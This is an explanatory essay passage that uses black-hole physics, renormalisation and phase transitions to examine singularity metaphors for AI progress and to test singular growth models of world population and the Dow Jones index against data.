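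Hut describes the centre of a black hole as a point of infinite density, and says that physicists call it a "singularity" as a manner of speaking. They mean an unknown inner core, which a more accurate theory of gravity will probably describe without an infinity. Physicists commonly expect general relativity to fail where quantum effects on gravity become strong. In the Milky Way's central black hole, that would be about 10^(-20) metres from the centre, far smaller than a proton. General relativity might therefore be right about almost all of the interior, but no one outside the horizon can check.

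Physicists were long unsure whether a real collapse would produce a singularity. The early calculations assumed a perfect sphere, in which all the matter falls towards a single point, like light through the perfect lens in the first section. Matter falling slightly off-centre might miss that point and fly apart again. In 1963 the Soviet physicists Evgeny Lifshitz and Isaak Khalatnikov argued that an uneven collapse would normally avoid a singularity.

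Roger Penrose proved in 1965 that unevenness doesn't prevent it. The proof begins with a closed surface, such as a slightly dented sphere. Normally, if the whole surface flashes, the light that travels outwards spreads over a growing area. Penrose assumed that gravity has become so strong that the area shrinks even for the outgoing light. Physicists call this a trapped surface. Let u be the relative rate at which the area of a small bundle of rays shrinks, and let s measure distance along them. As long as energy is never negative in a certain sense, gravity can only focus light, and

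du/ds ≥ u²/2

This feedback produces hyperbolic growth. If u starts at u₀, it reaches infinity within a distance of 2/u₀, provided the rays extend that far. An infinite u means that the rays cross.

Light rays can cross without ending, as they do after passing through a lens. But if every ray from the flash reached a crossing point, the boundary of the region that the flash could influence would close up into a finite surface. Penrose showed that no such boundary can exist in a space that extends without limit and whose present state determines its future. At least one ray must therefore end before it reaches a crossing point, after a finite distance, and general relativity gives no way to continue it.

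Penrose's theorem concerns paths that end. It doesn't show that density or curvature becomes infinite, where the paths end, or what happens to matter there. Roy Kerr, who found the solution for rotating black holes, argued in 2023 that a light ray of finite length doesn't necessarily imply a singularity. Most physicists expect something extreme at the centre of a black hole, but they need more than Penrose's theorem to say what it is. The theorem also depends on assumptions, including one about energy that quantum effects can violate.

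### Are we past the event horizon?

Writers on technology have compared the future to different parts of a black hole. Vinge's 1983 column used the centre, and Kurzweil later preferred the event horizon. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the horizon differently in a June 2025 essay. He wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon" and that the take-off had started, although life so far was much less weird than one might expect.

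The physics supports the comparison to an event horizon better than its critics tend to admit. Nothing physical becomes infinite at an event horizon, so Kurzweil can fairly say that infinity is irrelevant to the comparison. Crossing the horizon of a large black hole is uneventful, so calm daily life is not evidence that society has yet to cross its own.

Someone crossing a black hole's horizon could not detect it with local measurements. The horizon separates events that can send a signal to a distant observer from those that never can, so its position depends partly on matter that has yet to fall in. If someone were floating at the centre of a huge hollow shell of collapsing matter, the horizon would form at the centre and spread outwards to meet the shell. It would pass the person while the space around them was still empty and they felt no gravity from the shell, and they would already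 be unable to escape.

A defender of the comparison could say the same of society. Past investments, rivalries and discoveries may already have committed people to building minds they can neither understand nor control, even though the effects have not yet appeared. Nobody can tell beforehand what such minds will do, just as nobody outside a black hole can see in.

### Forecasts and signals

A prediction horizon moves forward with the forecaster. In 1983, Vinge could not have described the world of 2026, but today anyone can read about it in a newspaper. A forecast for a given day also improves as the day approaches, even in Li and colleagues' model, where the range of likely dates for a singularity narrows only in proportion to the time remaining. A black hole's horizon is different, because an astronomer who flies closer and stops just outside it still receives nothing from inside.

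Some horizons in physics depend on the observer. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, light leaving very distant galaxies today will never reach us, and observers in another galaxy have a different limit. But like a black hole's horizon, this kind blocks signals, and waiting doesn't bring what lies beyond it into view. A forecaster's horizon is much more like a sailor's, because what lies beyond it comes into view as the sailor moves forward.

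Predictability also fades gradually, and faster for some things than others. Demographers can estimate how many 60-year-olds there will be in 2060, because those people have already been born, but nobody can name that year's most popular song. An event horizon is a sharp boundary. In general relativity, a flash of light sent straight outwards from one metre outside it will escape, and one sent from a metre inside will not. The loss of predictability is more like the fading image of a person falling towards the horizon, although that fading happens outside it. As someone neared the horizon of the Milky Way's central black hole, the frequency of their light reaching a distant observer would halve about once a minute.

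The larger problem is that an event horizon blocks signals from the interior but doesn't prevent us from predicting what happens there. General relativity makes definite predictions for the interior and fails only near the centre, so we can calculate how long a person has left after crossing, as in the table above. On this point, Vinge's original image of the singularity was better than Kurzweil's event horizon, because the known laws fail at the centre but still allow predictions at the horizon.

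A black hole's event horizon blocks signals that would otherwise reach observers outside, but no signal from the future reaches us today, whether or not a singularity lies in between. We therefore can't conclude that a date is special because we receive no signals from beyond it. People forecast the future from what they know now. If their forecasts of a world with superhuman minds fail, it is because they don't know enough about how those minds would act.

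### Who stands outside?

Physicists define an event horizon as the boundary of a region from which no signal can reach an observer who stays far away. Society has no such observer, because everybody moves into the future together. Even people who refused to use advanced AI would breathe the same air and hear the news. Kurzweil compares the distant observer to people with unenhanced minds, who can't follow what is going on. But those people would still receive plenty of signals, even if they had difficulty understanding them.

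There is also no established equation for locating society's horizon. For a black hole, r_s = 2GM/c² gives the horizon's radius from the mass, and astronomers can test it. In 2019, astronomers using the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio dishes, published an image of a dark patch at the centre of the galaxy M87. Its size fits a mass of 6.5 billion Suns, close to the mass inferred earlier from the motions of nearby stars. An astronomer who says that a probe has crossed a horizon can give the mass, the distance and the margin of error.

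Altman's claim has no such numbers behind it. The growth equations in earlier sections come closest, but their dates shift by decades with small changes in an exponent. They also give the date when a quantity becomes infinite, while Altman's claim requires the last date on which people could still turn back. The hollow shell shows that people can cross a horizon without noticing, but physicists know this only because they can use a tested theory to work out where the horizon is. Without such a theory, we can't tell from the lack of visible change whether we have crossed a horizon or whether one exists at all.

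The comparison also implies that the outcome is unavoidable, which most people who use it don't intend. Everything inside a black hole reaches the centre whatever anyone does, and some attempts to escape only shorten the fall. Altman expects things to go well and recommends steps to make them go well, which would be pointless if the comparison were exact. Unlike the position of a black hole's horizon, a society's ability to turn back from a technology depends partly on whether its members think they can. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although these were then in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world. They might never have tried if people had been convinced that it was too late to turn back.

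### Points of no return

Defenders can reply that a metaphor doesn't have to match in every detail. On this view, Kurzweil claims only that it is hard to see past a certain point, and Altman claims only that there is no way back. Both claims are reasonable, and objections about coordinates and distant observers don't refute them.

But then the comparison with a black hole no longer supports these claims either. Vinge's argument that lesser minds cannot foresee what greater ones will do has to be judged without it. The claim that the change is irreversible also needs its own evidence, for example that competing companies and countries can't agree to stop, or that nobody can withdraw a method once it is public.

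The idea that people can cross a line without noticing is still worth taking seriously, but a canoeist above a waterfall illustrates it better than a black hole does. The current gets faster towards the edge, and at some point it becomes faster than the canoeist can paddle, though the water looks no different there. Physicists use the same river to explain black holes, with the speed of light as the top paddling speed. In a real river, though, a stronger paddler can go further downstream and still get back, and somebody on the bank can throw a rope to one who has gone too far.

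Unpredictability and irreversibility do not require exponential growth or an infinity. Weather forecasts fail without either. In the wild, a species passes a point of no return when its last fertile female dies. Its numbers can only fall after that, though the remaining animals may live for years.

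## Can renormalisation tell us what happens at a social singularity?

We cannot yet use renormalisation to work out what happens at a social singularity. Physicists use it to get finite predictions from calculations that give infinity. It works because the predictions hardly depend on what happens at very small scales, where the theory may be wrong. People who have applied such ideas to population and economic growth have mostly copied the first step, stopping a model before it reaches infinity, and their forecasts depend heavily on how they stop it.

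### How a measurement absorbs an infinity

The calculated voltage one metre from an infinitely long, electrically charged wire is infinite. Each short piece of wire contributes less the further away it is, but the contributions shrink too slowly to have a finite total.

A cutoff, a scale beyond which the calculation ignores everything, makes the answer finite. If the calculation includes only the wire within a kilometre on either side, the voltage in suitable units is 15.202 at a distance of one metre and 13.816 at two metres. If it includes the wire within a thousand kilometres, the figures are 29.017 and 27.631. All four numbers depend on the cutoff, but the difference between one metre and two is 1.386 in both cases. Somebody who measures the voltage at one metre can therefore calculate it at any other nearby distance, whatever the cutoff.

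In particle physics, the trouble comes from very short distances instead of very long ones. Butterfield and Bouatta (2014), in *Renormalization for Philosophers*, compare an electron to a ping-pong ball held under water in a bath. The surrounding water makes the ball push upwards as if its mass were negative. Unlike the ball, which can be taken out of the water, an electron can't be taken out of the electromagnetic field. The field fluctuates at every wavelength, and in the usual calculation each tenfold range of wavelengths changes the electron's charge by about the same amount. Since the theory has no shortest wavelength, the total change is infinite.

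Physicists therefore ignore all fluctuations above some very high energy Λ. The result then depends on Λ and on the "bare" charge that the electron would have without its surroundings. As *Introductory Lectures on Quantum Field Theory* explains, nobody can measure the bare charge, so for each value of Λ physicists choose the bare charge that makes the calculated charge match the measured one. They then write every other prediction in terms of the measured charge, and Λ drops out.

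The electron's mass needs the same treatment. With these two measured numbers, the theory of electrons and light predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism, and experiments agree to ten digits. A "non-renormalisable" theory, by contrast, needs infinitely many measured quantities to absorb the cutoff, as *Lectures on Field Theory and the Standard Model* (2023) explains.

For two decades this looked like a lucky trick. Between 1965 and 1975, Kenneth Wilson, Leo Kadanoff, Michael Fisher and others explained why it works. Events at much shorter distances affect an experiment almost entirely through those few measured quantities. According to *What is Renormalization?*, the remaining error shrinks as 1/Λ², so unknown physics that begins at a thousand times the energy of the experiment changes the result by roughly one part in a million.

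### The Landau pole

The measured charge itself depends on how closely one looks. Pairs of charged particles that briefly appear around an electron hide part of its charge, so a probe that gets closer meets a stronger force. Getting closer takes more energy. Physicists describe the strength of electromagnetism by a number α, which is about 1/137 at large distances. The simplest treatment counts only electrons and their antiparticles, and gives

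dα/ds = (2/3π)α²

where s is the natural logarithm of the energy. This is the equation of hyperbolic growth with r = 2, except that s takes the place of time. At first α rises by only 0.36% for each tenfold increase in energy. But 1/α falls in a straight line, as *Quantum Field Theory* shows for forces of this kind, and the line reaches zero at about 10^280 times the energy of an electron at rest. The formula in *Landau Pole and the Nature of 1/N_f Expansion Series in Quantum Electrodynamics* gives the same figure. Physicists call this point the Landau pole, after Lev Landau, who drew attention to it in the 1950s.

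Jian, Barnes and Das Sarma (2020), in *Landau poles in condensed matter systems*, give a general test for a Landau pole. The test is the same as the blow-up condition for growth models, with s in place of time.

Hardly anyone expects an infinite force at the Landau pole. It lies at about 10^286 electronvolts, and physicists expect gravity to require a new theory at 10^28. The pole's position also depends on which particles the calculation includes. Adding the quarks and the other known charged particles of matter to the same equation changes the slope of one straight line, which moves the pole down to about 10^44 electronvolts.

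More importantly, the equation is an approximation for small α, and α is large near the pole. In *Triviality of quantum electrodynamics revisited*, Djukanovic and Gegelia (2017) found that the pole disappears when they include the next corrections. *Is there a Landau Pole Problem in QED?* replaced continuous space with a grid of points and found that the pole lies in a region the theory cannot reach. It also concluded that the theory still needs a cutoff for its particles to interact at all. *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, that a Landau pole is a sign of an incomplete theory.

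Crystals are a useful comparison because they have a real cutoff, in that no wave in a crystal can be much shorter than the distance between neighbouring atoms. Jian and colleagues studied a quantum magnet and graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In both, the simplest calculation gives a Landau pole. In the magnet, a second interaction that the simplest theory leaves out can stop the growth at a fixed, finite strength. In graphene, the pole disappears in the next approximation. Physicists can calculate what replaces the infinity in these materials because they know what the simple theory omitted.

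The strong force, which holds quarks together, grows with distance. Its simplest formula becomes infinite at roughly the size of a proton. At that scale, quarks bind into protons and neutrons and never appear alone, though the force itself stays finite. A singularity in an approximate formula may therefore mark a real change, as it does for the strong force, or no known change, as in electromagnetism. We can't tell which from the formula alone, and even for the strong force, nobody could deduce the existence of protons from it.

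### Phase transitions in finite samples

Physicists also meet infinities when matter changes from one state to another. Iron loses its permanent magnetism at 770 °C. As hot iron cools towards that temperature, it responds more and more strongly to a weak magnetic field. In the standard theory, the response goes to infinity like a hyperbola raised to a power, with temperature in place of time.

A true singularity requires infinitely many atoms, so no real piece of iron can have one. To calculate the iron's properties, physicists add up one term, e^(-E/kT), for every possible arrangement of its atoms, where E is the energy of the arrangement, T is the temperature and k is a constant. If each atom can point up or down, N atoms have 2^N arrangements. Every term is positive and varies smoothly with temperature, so any finite sum of them is also positive and smooth. The logarithm of that sum, from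 which the other properties follow, is therefore smooth too.

In a finite sample, the peak is rounded. As iron approaches the transition, its atoms line up with each other over larger and larger regions. Once these regions are as big as the sample, they can't grow further, and the response levels off. For a one-centimetre cube of iron, this happens about 20 billionths of a degree from the transition, far too close to notice. For a grain ten nanometres across, it happens several degrees away. Physicists can check the theory by measuring grains of different sizes.

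Renormalisation explains why the theory works for so many materials. Physicists group the atoms into small blocks, treat each block as one larger atom, and repeat. With each round, most details of the original forces matter less. Near the transition, only a few features still matter, such as whether the material is a thin layer or a solid lump. This is why some magnets follow the same power laws as a fluid near the temperature at which liquid and vapour become indistinguishable.

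One kind of transition follows a curve close to exp(1/(t* - t)), which grows faster than exponentially and diverges at the finite point t*. Vadim Berezinskii, Michael Kosterlitz and David Thouless worked out the theory of this transition in the early 1970s for very thin layers, such as films of liquid helium. Tiny whirlpools in the film pair up with others that spin in the opposite direction, and above a certain temperature the pairs separate. As the film cools towards that temperature, the distance over which its parts move in step grows as exp(b/√x), where x is the fraction by which the temperature exceeds the transition temperature and b is a constant.

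If b is 1.5, a typical theoretical value, and the starting length is 0.3 nanometres, the distance is about 34 nanometres at 10% above the transition and a millimetre at 1% above. At 0.1% above, it would be 120 million kilometres. A film one centimetre wide therefore departs from the formula about 0.75% above the transition, whereas the iron cube follows its own formula until it is within a few parts in a hundred billion of its transition. A quantity that diverges faster reaches the size of the sample sooner, so the formula fails further from its singularity.

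### Ripples before a singularity

Johansen and Sornette, who dated the singularity in population to 2052, took two ideas from this physics. They attributed the recent slowdown to finite-size rounding, and they used renormalisation to justify adding oscillations to their growth curve.

Let x be the time left until the singularity. If stretching x by any factor multiplies the quantity by a number that depends only on that factor, then the quantity must be a power of x, as it is for a hyperbola. If this holds only for one particular factor λ and its powers, the quantity may also oscillate around the power law, as long as the oscillation repeats each time x shrinks by a factor of λ. This pattern is called "log-periodic" because it repeats at equal intervals in the logarithm of x. It appears in the formula as cos(ω ln x), with λ = e^(2π/ω).

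For world population they found ω to be about 6.3, which makes λ about 2.7. A ripple that peaks 300 years before the singularity peaks again 111, 41, 15 and 5.6 years before it. The ripples amounted to 5–10% of the main trend, and including them in the formula cut its error by about three-quarters. The Dow Jones share index gave a similar ω, about 6.5. Researchers had already reported log-periodic patterns in cracking materials and in share prices before crashes.

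This agreement is less impressive than it seems. The formula with ripples has seven adjustable numbers instead of four, and there were few population figures to fit. The fit gave two solutions, with singularities in 2056 and 2079. For the Dow Jones, the paper accepted only fits with ω between 4.5 and 9, in line with its authors' earlier work on crashes, and discarded most of the others. The Dow's ω was therefore quite likely to be close to the population's. The paper also gave no specific reason why human history should look the same when stretched by a factor of 2.7 but not by a factor of 2.

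Li and colleagues' model of AI research does produce such ripples. In it, equal-sized ideas arrive at random, faster and faster, and their average rate of arrival is log-periodic if one measures time backwards from the singularity, which an observer can't do without knowing its date. The ripples are also tiny, because the random waits between ideas blur them. Even if each idea multiplies capability tenfold, the main ripple is only about 0.02% of the average rate by their formula.

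The Dow Jones fit can be checked against later data. With the index at around 11,000 in early 2000, Johansen and Sornette's formula predicted 36,000–40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they warned that the numbers would become unreliable closer to the singularity. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. Between those dates it grew by about 4% a year, while the forecast for the years up to 2026 required about 15% a year. Steady growth of 6% a year from 2000, with no singularity, would have brought the index to 36,000 in 2020 and 40,000 in 2022. For the 40,000 level, that is closer to the actual date than the formula's prediction.

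### A peak of 8.23 billion

Yakovenko replaces the singularity in population with a peak. On a hyperbola, 1/N falls in a straight line to zero, where N is the population. Yakovenko bends the line so that it misses zero:

1/N = √((t* - t)² + τ²)/C

Here t* is 2030, C is 263 billion person-years, and the cutoff τ is 32 years. Long before 2030, τ makes little difference and the curve is nearly a hyperbola. The population peaks in 2030 at C/τ, or 8.23 billion, then declines symmetrically, reaching 5.82 billion in 2062. The formula comes from quantum physics, where two energy levels that seem about to cross often bend away from each other. Yakovenko also cites measurements of certain crystals. Their response to an electric field should become infinite at one temperature, but in some samples it only peaks there.

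The formula fits the population data from 1700 to 2023 well. Yakovenko used the World Bank's count, which FRED's *Population, Total for World* (2026) continues to mid-2025. The world then had 8.215 billion people, 74.5 million more than a year before, whereas the formula gives an increase of 39 million. If growth continued at the actual pace, the population passed Yakovenko's maximum in about September 2025, more than four years earlier than the formula predicts.

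Demographers expect a much later and higher peak. In July 2026 the UN was still forecasting 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 10.6 billion in 2092. Yakovenko replies that the UN keeps lowering its forecasts, and the United Nations (2024) figure for 2100 was indeed 700 million lower than the one from a decade earlier. He also says a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history.

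The decline after the peak is harder to defend. A fall from 8.23 billion to 5.82 billion in 32 years is an average loss of 75 million people a year. About 62 million people die each year now, and the number will rise as the large generations born since 1950 grow old. Unless a catastrophe kills vast numbers of people, births would have to drop almost at once from about 130 million a year to a small fraction of that. Birth rates are falling much more slowly than this.

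The cutoff also differs from the one in renormalisation because Yakovenko's peak changes in proportion to 1/τ, whereas physicists' predictions stay the same when they change Λ. A τ of 25.5 years would give the UN's peak of 10.3 billion, though still in 2030. He suggests that the human lifespan sets the limit, because a population can't transform itself much faster than people live and die, and he notes that 2τ is 64 years, roughly a lifetime. But if 2τ were 73 years, about today's life expectancy, the peak would be 7.2 billion, which the world passed in 2012. The lifespan argument gives a plausible reason for some cutoff, but it is too imprecise to give the size of the peak.

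Other cutoffs give different forecasts. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza applied one to the yearly increase in population instead of to population itself. With Yakovenko's values of C and τ, Kapitza's formula follows almost the same hyperbola in the distant past, but it gives 12.9 billion people in 2030 and levels off at about 26 billion. Yakovenko rightly objects that this version doesn't fit the data, because the yearly increase has already peaked. His objection relies on population data, as the mathematics of cutoffs doesn't favour a peak over a plateau.

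*Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) derives three futures from one equation taken from the physics of glass. In it, the relative growth rate is proportional to e^(Ky), where y is the population compared with its size at the start of the period. With the positive K that fits 1929–1978, the population becomes infinite as early as 2053. With the negative K that fits the years since 1970, it keeps growing and reaches 74 billion in 2260. In the paper's deliberate worst case, the Earth can support only two billion people, that limit takes effect today, and the population halves by 2064. The futures differ because of K and the assumed limit, which both have to come from outside the equation.

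### What would have to drop out

Mathematically, renormalisation can apply to more than particles. *A hint of renormalization* presents the method without a specific physical model, to separate the general procedure from quantum theory. But societies may not meet the conditions under which the method works.

Above all, renormalisation requires that small-scale details stop mattering at large scales. An engineer can calculate the waves in a harbour without knowing anything about water molecules, because a ten-metre wave is some thirty billion times as long as the space between molecules. Nobody has found a comparable gap between individuals and humanity. For example, in 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia from air in a laboratory, and fertiliser made by that process now helps to grow food for roughly half the world. A mutation in a virus a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across can also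 lower life expectancy on every continent.

A population's size also doesn't determine how fast it grows. In about 2022, Ethiopia and Japan each had around 125 million people, but the median age was about 19 in Ethiopia and about 48 in Japan. Ethiopia was growing by more than 2% a year while Japan was shrinking, so no equation in which growth depends only on population size could describe both. For the same reason, the UN's demographers track births and deaths by age and country. Even if differences between countries average out, age structure still matters for the world as a whole, because there are so many young people today that the total will go on rising for some time even if they have small families.

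The laws also have to stay fixed. An electron's charge was the same in 1929 as it is now, so a physicist can measure it once and keep using the value. Zaccone and Trachenko's K changed sign in about 1970. They suggest that better education may have been responsible, which is plausible, but somebody who measured K perfectly in 1965 would still have expected a singularity. If every era needs a new measured quantity, the theory resembles a non-renormalisable one, which requires infinitely many measurements. Such theories can still be useful over a limited range, as can population forecasts for the next twenty years.

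Physicists can heat the same piece of iron a hundred times, or cut it into grains and check whether the rounding depends on size as the theory requires. Johansen and Sornette may be right that something like a finite-size effect slowed population growth, but humanity has only one history and, at any time, one size, so they can't compare our world with one ten times larger.

Finally, unlike iron, people can change their behaviour in response to a forecast. The missile scientist Song Jian warned that China could have more than four billion people within a century, and in 1980 his projections helped persuade its leaders to limit most couples to one child. The forecast therefore changed the birth rate on which it was based. A believable date for a stock market crash would have a similar effect, because investors would sell before it.

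### Laws that hold for every city

The best reply is that some details of society don't affect its large-scale patterns. In many countries the second-largest city has about half as many people as the largest, the third-largest about a third, and so on. Economists can derive this pattern by assuming that cities grow randomly, at rates that don't depend on their size, whatever causes that growth. Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues found in 2007 that a city twice as large as another typically has about a tenth more economic output per person and needs about a tenth less cable and road per person. Similar rules held in countries with very different governments and levels of wealth.

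Johansen and Sornette make a more general argument for studying totals. A material under stress gives off tiny sounds as it cracks. They report that analysing each sound in detail does little to predict when the whole piece will break, and that adding all the sounds together works much better. On this view, demographers who divide the world by age and region risk missing a change that involves everyone at once. That could happen, but engineers learned which total to watch by breaking many samples, and nobody can run the same tests on civilisations.

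Cities come closer to a repeatable experiment, since there are thousands of them, of every size. Bettencourt and colleagues' equation for city growth has a finite-time singularity when output rises faster than population. In this model, a city below a certain size shrinks, and one above it grows explosively. Yakovenko points out that when West applied the equation to the whole world, that threshold didn't match the population record. The rules about output and roads come mostly from comparing large and small cities in the same year, rather than from following one city towards a singularity. No city has come near one, so nobody knows whether the rules would still hold.
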